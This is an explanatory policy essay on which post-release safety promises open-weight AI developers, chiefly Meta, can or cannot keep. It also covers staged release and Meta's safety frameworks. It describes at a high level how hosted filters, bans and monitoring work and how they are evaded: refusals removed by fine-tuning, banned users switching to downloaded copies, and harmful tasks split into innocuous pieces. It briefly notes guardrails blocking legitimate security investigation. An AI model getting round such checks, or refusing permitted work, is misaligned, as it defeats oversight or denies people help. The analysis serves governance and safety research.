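# Safety promises that open-weight AI developers cannot make or keep after release, and how to read Meta's record

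## Open weights, hosted models and the five promises

An open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Developers of both kinds make public promises about preventing harm, and several of the most common promises assume that the developer runs the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that many safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. The developer largely loses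 these powers once the weights are public.

### Weights, copies and modifications

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers, to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and uses 42 billion of them at any one step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two desktop Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. Someone with that hardware can download the files, disconnect from the internet and use the model for years without Meta seeing any requests.

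The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from secret to fully public. Models at the first level are used only inside the company. At the next three levels, people can use the model only through an app, outside programs can call it through an API, or customers can also adapt it through the API, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. The developer keeps the weights at all four of these levels. At the fifth, which includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, the developer releases the weights, and the last two levels add the training data and code. Many people call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers don't release the data and training code. The difference hardly matters for the promises discussed here, since nobody needs the training data to run the model.

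A developer can release the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

Other companies can also host an open-weight model. Meta's announcement names seven services that sell access to Muse Spark Open, including Groq and Together AI. Each service can monitor its own customers and ban them. Here, though, "hosted model" means a model hosted by its developer. Meta does not run these services' servers, so a Together AI customer is not using a hosted model in this sense.

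Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It takes far less computing than the original training and is a major reason people want open weights. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The same procedure can also remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Developers who release open weights actively support fine-tuning. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced ready-made tools for training the model further, either on example answers or by rewarding good outputs.

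A derivative is a model made by modifying a released one, whether heavily or hardly at all. For instance, the company Unsloth converted Meta's Muse Spark Open into a file format suited to local use. It published the result as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under Meta's licence, on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The release includes a version compressed to roughly four bits per weight. In distillation, a developer instead trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which does not require access to the larger model's weights.

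The licence sets the conditions on which people may use the weights. In 2026 Meta released its small model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits nearly any use, but released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found that this licence contains most of the restrictions that open-model developers have complained about for years. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement. Users must accept an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs. These obligations fall on the person who downloads the model, so the licence should not be read as a safety promise by the developer. The developer may or may not also undertake to find and pursue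 people who ignore these terms.

### The five promises

Put plainly, and with an example of how each works on a hosted model, the promises are these:

1. The developer will monitor use. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so software there can log it, scan both the question and the answer, and flag an account that keeps asking for working malware.
2. The developer will ban abusers. It cancels the account or the API key (the code that identifies a customer's software), and the next request from that customer gets no answer.
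3. The developer will respond to incidents. Suppose users discover a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals. The developer can add a filter or swap in a corrected model, and every user has the fix the same day, whether or not they have heard of the problem.
4. The developer will withdraw a faulty model. It switches the model off, or puts the previous version back, and nobody outside has a copy to carry on with.
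5. The developer will restrict fine-tuning. On a hosted model the customer uploads training examples and the developer's own computers do the training. The developer can inspect the examples, test the result before the customer gets to use it, or decline to offer fine-tuning at all.

A developer that hosts its model can do these things, but it may not do them, or may do them badly. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect, for example when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and that zealous enforcement can lock out people doing legitimate safety research. Tse and colleagues add that a hosted provider has only a narrow view of what customers do with the outputs. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it gives the developer the means to keep its promises, which it may still fail to do.

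### Promises, duties and silence

All five promises concern what happens after release, but developers also make promises about what they do before it. A developer may promise to filter dangerous material out of the training data, to test whether the model helps with weapons, or to hold back a model that fails the test. It can keep these promises just as well when it plans to publish the weights. For example, Meta reports that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that it evaluated the model against the release thresholds in its own safety framework.

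The distinction is less clear when a pre-release assessment depends on safeguards that must keep working after release. Muse Wonder, a hosted model that Meta launched the same week, is an example. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would reach Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta rated the remaining risk with safeguards in place as moderate or lower. That assessment was complete on launch day, but it stays true only while the safeguards work.

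Most of the commitments developers have made on these subjects are voluntary rather than legal duties, including the safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues observe that there are no standardised external audits of those frameworks. Laws have begun to address some of the same subjects. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for general-purpose models whether or not their developers have promised anything.

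The AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from part of Article 53, which covers documentation, unless they pose systemic risk, a category for roughly the most capable models with the widest effects (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, presents Meta's open releases as qualifying for this exemption. That is plausible for Glimmer, which has an Apache licence, but much less so for Muse Spark Open, because of its revenue limit and list of forbidden uses.

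A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the Act. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign. A signatory that hid a serious incident would be breaking its commitment under the Code. Meta made no such commitment, though hiding a serious incident might still break the law, depending on the model.

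### Meta's open and hosted models

Meta is the natural test case because it now offers both open-weight and hosted models, and because it was for a long time the best-known Western company publishing its weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, traces Meta's open releases to the first Llama model in February 2023 and contrasts them with the approach of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have generally kept their most advanced models closed. In April 2026 Meta departed from its usual practice and launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, without releasing the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an upgrade in July.

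In August Meta partly returned to open weights. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a personal computer. On the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay warning against leaving advanced AI in the control of a few companies, institutions or governments, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta also said it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

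By the time Meta did so, in October, version 1.2 was no longer its most advanced model. Meta had released version 1.3 in early September without deciding whether to publish its weights. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) then presented the company's most capable models so far, which Meta offered through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, but not for download. According to Kitson, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Those reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because in November *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced Muse Ember, a cheap model for routine tasks, as available through Meta's API and did not mention weights.

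Leaving aside image and video generators, the sequence runs as follows.

| Launch | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama family | Open-weight |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Hosted |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted |
| By August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Hosted at first; weights followed in October |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open-weight, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted; decision on weights left open |
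| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Hosted |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2 with extra safety training) | Open-weight, Muse Model License |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Hosted |

As of early December 2026, the Muse family has two open-weight models, Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, and there is no public sign that Meta has decided to open version 1.3, Wonder or Ember. The open models are not the company's best. Lambert places Muse Wonder close to the leading hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Muse Spark Open behind the strongest Chinese open-weight models.

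Version 1.2 is the most useful of these for comparison because Meta has offered nearly the same model as a hosted service and as a download. Meta could in principle carry out all five promises on the hosted version. For the downloadable version, it had to build whatever protection it could into the weights beforehand, and the model card, the document that accompanies the release, recommends that deployers add their own guardrails.

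Versions 1.2 and 1.3 also show why it matters whether a developer made a promise at all. In August Meta said that it planned to publish the weights of 1.2. It set no deadline, but anyone could check whether the files had appeared, and in October they did. Meta promised nothing about 1.3, so it will break no commitment if it never publishes those weights. Counting broken promises gives zero for both versions, which hides the fact that Meta did what it said it would do only for 1.2.

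## What the developer loses when the weights are downloaded

A developer can monitor or block requests, or ban users, only where requests pass through systems it controls. Requests to a hosted model do this several times before the user gets an answer, while requests to a downloaded copy of the same model never do.

### One request, hosted and local

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for working code to break into a hospital's patient records. The request arrives with a login or an API key, so the developer's server first looks up the account and can reject the request if the account is banned or sending requests too fast. The developer may also know who the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

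Next an input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, checks the question and can block it. If the question gets through, the main model may still refuse because of its training. An output filter then checks the model's answer before the user sees it, which catches some harmful answers to innocent-sounding questions. The server logs the exchange under the account. Other software searches the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal and passes suspicious accounts to human reviewers, who can close an account or use what they find to improve the filters. The details differ between companies. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), Anthropic's automated systems screen queries for hacking and biological weapons risks, and the company can shut accounts down.

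The same request can also go to a downloaded model such as GLM-5.3, an open-weight model published in August 2026 by Z.ai, the Chinese developer that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework. According to its download page, *GLM-5.3*, the user installs vLLM, a free program that runs language models, starts it with the model's name, and sends requests to an address on the user's own machine. There is no Z.ai account to look up, and no filter checks the question or the answer unless the user installs one. Any log the program keeps is on the user's disk, and no reviewer at Z.ai will see it.

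Once someone has downloaded the weights, the only obstacle to a request for hospital-hacking code is the model's trained refusal, which is part of the weights. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. The user can remove the refusal by training the model further, though the effort required depends on the safeguard.

Some developers publish filters alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review by 22 researchers from universities, companies and research institutes, calls such tools valuable but trivial for anyone with the model to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) says removable filters still prevent accidental harm and stop unsophisticated users, and that companies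 can build them into their own products. A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 for its staff has good reason to keep the filter on, but someone using the model to attack the hospital does not.

### The five promises after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to keep the most advanced models from open release, lists seven things a host can do, from monitoring usage to discontinuing the model. It says the developer can no longer do any of these to a downloaded copy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, goes further and states that none of the host's interventions exist once the weights are public. This is right about a copy on a private machine but too strong about the release as a whole, since other people have yet to download the model and many who have will listen to the developer.

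After release, the developer may therefore be unable to carry out a promise, or it may be able to act but without affecting the person who holds a copy of the weights, or its action may still reach some users.

A developer cannot monitor a private copy of its model because it receives none of the requests. Tse and colleagues add that it cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. A host that misses abuse can hire reviewers or build a better classifier, but Meta cannot see what someone types into a disconnected computer, however hard it tries. The developer can see only what people make public. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US telecommunications agency, notes that modifications may be hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result.

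Meta can still ban a user who breaks its acceptable use policy by ending their right to the model, but the files they downloaded will keep working. A court might enforce the licence, but that takes a lawsuit and an identifiable defendant, and without logs the developer seldom knows who the user is. Release also weakens bans on the developer's own service, because someone whom Meta bans from its API for misusing Muse Spark 1.2 can download nearly the same model and carry on.

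The developer can keep part of its promise to respond to incidents. If a user reports a phrasing that defeats the model's refusals, the developer can investigate, publish a warning and release corrected weights. But it cannot guarantee that anyone adopts the update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Those who do will mostly be people harmed by the flaw, such as a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, while an attacker who relies on the flaw will keep the old version. Corrected weights therefore do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse. Derivatives don't update automatically either. If Meta corrected Muse Spark Open, Unsloth's compressed version would stay the same until somebody converted the new weights and users downloaded them again. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, one unrepaired flaw can cause related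 failures across all of them.

Developers also keep some ability to withdraw a model, but how much depends on how quickly they act. They cannot withdraw existing copies, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted withdrawal among the options that developers permanently lose on release. But the institute noted in its 2025 guide that halting downloads can still slow the spread, and that a safer replacement can make the harmful model obsolete sooner. Taking the files down within an hour might stop most of the spread if nobody has reposted them, while doing so after a month may achieve little. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading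 more than 3 million times a month.

After release, the developer cannot restrict fine-tuning, because the training no longer runs on its computers. A licence can forbid certain kinds of fine-tuning but cannot prevent them, and Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough data and training a user can undo any model's safeguards. Before release, the developer can only make this more laborious. Not every user has to do that work, though. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, after which ordinary users need only download the altered version. Few open-weight developers would want to promise to restrict all fine-tuning anyway, since it is a large part of what they offer.

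| Promise | After release | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Impossible for private copies | Watch its own hosted service and publicly posted derivatives |
| Ban abusers | Possible, but without effect on the copy | Close accounts on its own service; declare the licence ended |
| Respond to incidents | Partly intact | Publish warnings and corrected weights, which users may ignore |
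| Withdraw a faulty model | Partly intact | Take down its own download page; offer a safer replacement |
| Restrict fine-tuning | Impossible | Make the weights harder to retrain before release; forbid some uses in the licence |

The two promises the developer can still partly keep, incident response and withdrawal, depend on other people's cooperation. They work when users read the developer's announcements and want a safe model.

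### A framework rewritten for open weights

Tse and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They went through the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, following its six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. At each stage they identified the protocols that rely on the developer controlling deployment, marked where open release breaks them, and proposed versions that don't need that control.

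The developer loses the most in mitigation. Framework 2.0 sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow model's risks are tolerable only with extra protection, which the framework provides through identity checks for users, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model. All three require the developer to control users' access to the model. Tse and colleagues therefore favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data before release, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned (though a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt). After release, they look to the repositories and companies that host the model for mitigation.

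Losing control of deployment also affects when a developer should withhold a model. On a hosted model, filters and bans reduce some of the risk. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability, and that developers should judge it by what a well-resourced team could get out of it after fine-tuning. They also consider a model that is found to belong in the red zone only after release. A host could switch it off, but for an open-weight model, they write, mitigation has to move to "ecosystem-level responses", which in practice means asking others to act.

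Casper and colleagues start from the threats rather than an existing rulebook, and identify 16 unsolved technical problems under five headings: filtering training data, training models to resist tampering, testing models under tampering, releasing in stages, and tracing models after they spread. They deliberately leave out enforcing use policies, reporting incidents, monitoring misuse and withdrawing hazardous models, which they class as non-technical. Only tracing operates after full release, and it gives the developer information about copies but no control over them.

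These works agree, but they are less independent than they look. Stephen Casper commented on a draft of Tse and colleagues' framework, which cites his paper, and one of his co-authors is Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This matters little for the central claim, which anyone can check by running a model offline. Z.ai's part in the framework strengthens the claim slightly, because a company that publishes its weights has a commercial reason to play down what it gives up, yet Z.ai put its name to a detailed account of the loss. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also acknowledged, when it announced GLM-5.3, that it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model after publication.

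### What remains within reach

Hosted controls fail too, but that doesn't make it possible to keep the promises after the weights are released. NTIA describes users talking closed models out of their refusals and removing safeguards through the developers' own fine-tuning services, and Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast with hosted models is "less clean in practice" than in principle. When a hosted control fails, the developer can still notice, repair the filter and close the account. NTIA adds that some defences against circumvention of hosted models, such as moderating what users send, do not work reliably once the weights are available.

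Strong test results against trick prompts don't guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold after its weights are downloaded, either. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, appeared potentially more robust to such prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards no matter how robust they are.

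Developers still fully control the copies they host, which may handle much of the traffic for very large models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, puts the minimum for running that model at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Tse and colleagues accordingly expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The hardware barrier is lower for smaller models, and it does not prevent misuse of Muse Glimmer, which Meta built to run on a personal computer. An attacker who wants to run a larger model can also rent a server for a few hours.

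Other companies that host the model, such as Together AI, can do nearly everything the developer could have done, and a repository such as Hugging Face can delete a derivative that breaks its rules. Tse and colleagues call these platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining levers. Z.ai tries to keep some control over hosts through its licence. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to outside customers, while smaller hosts face no such condition. Governments also have leverage. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if regulators apply them at the right chokepoints.

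Somebody else might keep these promises. A ban by Together AI does not fulfill a promise by Meta to ban abusers, and it is hard to say that Meta has broken one when Together AI does nothing. Platforms can also struggle to identify models that violate their own content policies among the very many they hold, as Casper and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, note about model repositories.

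Indirect monitoring gives the developer a partial view of how people use the downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, watching publicly posted derivatives, and sharing early warnings across the industry. Meta is well placed to study hosted abuse because it has offered Muse Spark 1.2 both as a hosted model and as downloadable weights. If customers of the hosted version keep trying to generate a certain kind of malware, Meta can reasonably suspect that people with the downloaded version are trying it too.

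Meta cannot infer from its hosted version how many people misuse the downloaded one. Someone whose requests keep hitting the filter has a good reason to switch to the download, which Meta cannot monitor, so the hosted version probably attracts a smaller share of determined abusers than the open one. Tse and colleagues claim only that signals from hosted use can reveal classes of misuse without closing the gap in visibility.

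Tracing tools have a similar limit. A developer can plant a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights or in the text the model produces, so that investigators can recognise a derivative later. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current text watermarks undetectable. Another method compares the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other, but tracing all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Both methods also require access to a model's weights or output, and investigators have neither when someone runs a model privately and doesn't publish what it writes.

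### Staged release

A developer can postpone the loss by opening access in steps and publishing the weights last. Until then, it can keep all five promises as well as any host can.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. According to model card figures reproduced by KIberblick, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Selected security partners tried the model in controlled settings first, and broader access, including an API, followed. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

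Two weeks is a short time to prepare. Z.ai had listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and each project's maintainers would have to write a patch and get users to install it. Still, the delay was unusual. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Z.ai's own GLM-4.5, though this doesn't prove that nobody did it. Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights. Concordia later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, and the framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so outside judgements of that release would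 be more credible.

The American company Thinking Machines proposed a longer sequence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026. The sequence begins with API access for a limited group, widens to general access under monitoring, and may end with open weights. Hosted fine-tuning comes between the API and the weights, and at that stage the provider can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, says this arrangement captures most of the benefits of openness.

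Besides delaying release, each stage has its own purpose. Security teams with early access can find and patch weaknesses, vetted researchers can study how the safeguards fail, and monitored public use shows the developer what people try to do with the model. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer that wants to learn how people would misuse the open weights should not restrict training data much during the fine-tuning stage, because strict rules would hide the behaviour it is trying to observe. They reason that with looser rules, customers would have little reason to disguise harmful training data. This seems optimistic, since an attacker who expects the weights to appear in a month can wait for them.

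Thinking Machines admits that its proposal is not yet a release standard. The proposal does not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that widening their access increases the number of people who could misuse the model. No schedule removes this tension. Without a stopping rule, a developer could find something worrying at every stage and still publish the model without breaking any commitment.

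Developers have technical ways to stop short of a full release. In split deployment, the developer publishes most of the model but keeps some layers on its own servers, so nobody can run the full model without the developer. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible intermediate stage, but warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. An encrypted version would be more secure, but existing methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

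Once the last stage is over, the earlier ones give the developer no further control. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. It deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks and judged the result not substantially more dangerous than existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that hundreds of versions with the safeguards stripped out have appeared since the release. The tests may have supported a sound decision to publish, but they could not affect what people did with the files afterwards.

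### How much harm the lost controls would have prevented

Knowing which controls a developer loses by releasing weights doesn't tell us how often those controls would have prevented harm. A hosted control prevents harm only if someone attempts something harmful with that model, the control catches the attempt, and the person then fails to find another way. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model, and its filters and bans stop 600 of them. If nine in ten of those 600 then switch to another model that serves them equally well, the controls kept only 60 people from misusing a model.

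Casper and colleagues accept that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. NTIA concluded the same about cyberattacks in 2024, but it assessed far weaker models than Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so its conclusion is a poor guide to that model. Anthropic, in a report that Newsroom America covered in October 2026, argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic earns its money from hosted models, while Z.ai's standing depends partly on open ones, and Anthropic's argument about risk does not show how many attacks have occurred.

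Developers often justify publishing weights by arguing that similar models are already available. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. The altered models gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. This argument is good for a single model well behind the leaders, but it is weaker as a general policy because each release joins the existing models against which developers compare the next one. Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can compound across successive releases.

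The controls also block some useful work, which a fair estimate of their value would have to subtract. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, without a developer's filter in the way, to investigate a security breach after guardrails on leading US models kept those models from helping.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) said that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating its absence as evidence of safety. The warning seems too strong for catastrophes, since people would notice one, and each year without one is at least weak evidence of safety. But it is apt for smaller harms. A host can count the accounts it has banned, but nobody keeps such a count for downloaded copies, and an investigator who finds malicious code may be unable to tell which model wrote it. Few reported cases could therefore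 mean that misuse is rare, or only that nobody can see it.

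## What Meta has promised in writing

Meta has made its main safety promises in three documents. It joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, published its own Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and replaced that with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. All three are voluntary, and most of their clauses concern work that Meta can finish before anyone downloads a model. Meta does not promise in any of them to ban people who misuse a downloaded copy, to withdraw a released model, or to stop others from fine-tuning it.

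### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds above which a risk is intolerable, and to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. If nothing could reduce the risk enough, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each organisation also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a few days before that summit opened.

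The fifth of the eight numbered commitments bears most directly on what happens after release. Signatories will "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments, which should include ways to monitor whether mitigations are adequate and to identify new ones when risks threaten to pass the thresholds. The wording does not distinguish hosted models from open ones. On a strict reading, Meta should notice and respond if someone strips the refusals from one of its models and makes it dangerous. But Meta agreed only to invest in such processes, so it could fairly say that it complies if it had a monitoring team but could not see private copies.

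A separate list of good practices includes giving outsiders incentives to find and report flaws. Meta can do this just as well for a downloaded model as for a hosted one, and perhaps better, because researchers can study the weights directly.

The signatories kept the right to change their approach, as long as they publicly explained what they changed and why. Meta changed its approach considerably in 2026.

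### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Both of Meta's frameworks start from disasters rather than a model's abilities. Meta names an outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with modest skills, and works out threat scenarios, which are the ways someone could cause it. It then tests whether a model would help. The 2025 framework covers hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

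Meta uses the test results to rate a model's risk. In the Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) called the risk "high" if the model gave significant help towards a threat scenario but did not make it possible. The risk was "critical" if the scenario would not happen without that particular model and Meta could not mitigate the danger. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* instead rates the risk "high" if deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor in it. A model now also counts as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario.

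| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development until Meta finds adequate mitigations | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are at acceptable levels; deploy only if mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| High | Do not release; work to reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if tested mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
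| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | Release | Deploy |

Meta's policy on high-risk models changed less than the labels imply. Even in 2025, Meta planned to apply mitigations until the risk was moderate, after which it could presumably release the model. The 2026 text makes this route explicit. Meta now rates the model before any safeguards are applied and judges the "residual risk" once they are in place, so it can release a model that is still rated high risk.

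The change for critical models is more substantial. The category now catches more models, but it no longer brings an automatic stop to development.

This matters more for open weights, because other people can retrain them. When safeguards are the reason Meta may release a high-risk model, the decision is sound only if those safeguards still work after retraining.

### Catching a breach under each version

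If a leaked memo showed that Meta had rated a model high-risk for biological weapons on the day it published the weights, that would be close to proof that Meta had broken its 2025 framework. The same memo would not by itself prove a violation of the 2026 framework, which lets Meta release a high-risk model after mitigating the risk. An outsider would also have to show that the mitigations were too weak, and Meta's own officials decide what is strong enough.

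Without a leak, however, outsiders could hardly check the 2025 rule. Meta did not promise to publish its ratings. It wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature for definitive numerical measures of how much a model helps an attacker, so senior staff would make the final decision. The scope was also uncertain, because the introduction applied the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the definitions at the end covered only models that exceed them. Under the narrower wording, a company slightly behind its rivals might never build a model that the framework covered.

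The 2026 definition is broader and covers any model reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Meta also promised to publish ratings, test results and the reasons for each release decision, and it gave some figures. One illustrative criterion for loss of control is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, which applies once a model is capable enough.

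An outsider could therefore more easily catch Meta breaking the 2026 version, but mainly in its reporting, because anyone can see that a report is missing or omits the rating. A bad release decision became harder to catch, because a judgement about mitigations replaced the plain "do not release". Overall, the new version is still probably a net gain for outsiders, who never had a way to see when "do not release" applied.

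### Sorting the promises

The table sorts the main safety promises in the three texts by when Meta must act and whose copies of a model the promise covers. A promise that appears in several texts counts once. The count leaves out clauses about staffing, whistleblowers, Meta's internal use of its models, and revisions of the frameworks.

| Promise | Text |
|---|---|
| **Before or at release (9)** | |
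| Assess catastrophic risks | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Withhold a model whose risk stays above the threshold | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Stop or limit development when the risk stays too high | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Protect unreleased weights from theft | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Publish information about each model's abilities and testing | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Test the model with tools that attackers could add | 2025, 2026 |
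| Train the model in dangerous skills before opening its weights, to find its limits | 2026 |
| Test an open model's safeguards against people who can retrain it | 2026 |
| Publish a description of intended behaviour and test the model against it | 2026 |
| **After release, only on systems Meta runs (4)** | |
| Filter misuse and follow response protocols | 2025 |
| Screen for sanctions and block access by location | 2025 |
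| Watch Meta's products for malicious hacking and failed safeguards | 2026 |
| Defend against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 2026 |
| **After release, downloaded copies included (6)** | |
| Check whether safeguards are still adequate | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Develop better ways to monitor released models | 2025, 2026 |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 2024 |
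| Identify and respond to incidents, reporting critical ones "as appropriate" | 2026 |
| Update a model's risk report after a major incident or when Meta opens a closed model | 2026 |
| Keep mitigations in place throughout the life of a model above a risk threshold | 2026 |

Someone else might split or merge a few of these promises. Meta could screen for sanctions on its download page, for instance, though that would not affect copies that people pass on. But no reasonable sorting would change the overall picture much. Nearly half of the promises are complete by the time Meta releases the weights, and most of those that extend to downloaded copies require Meta to learn or publish something, which it can do without controlling the copies.

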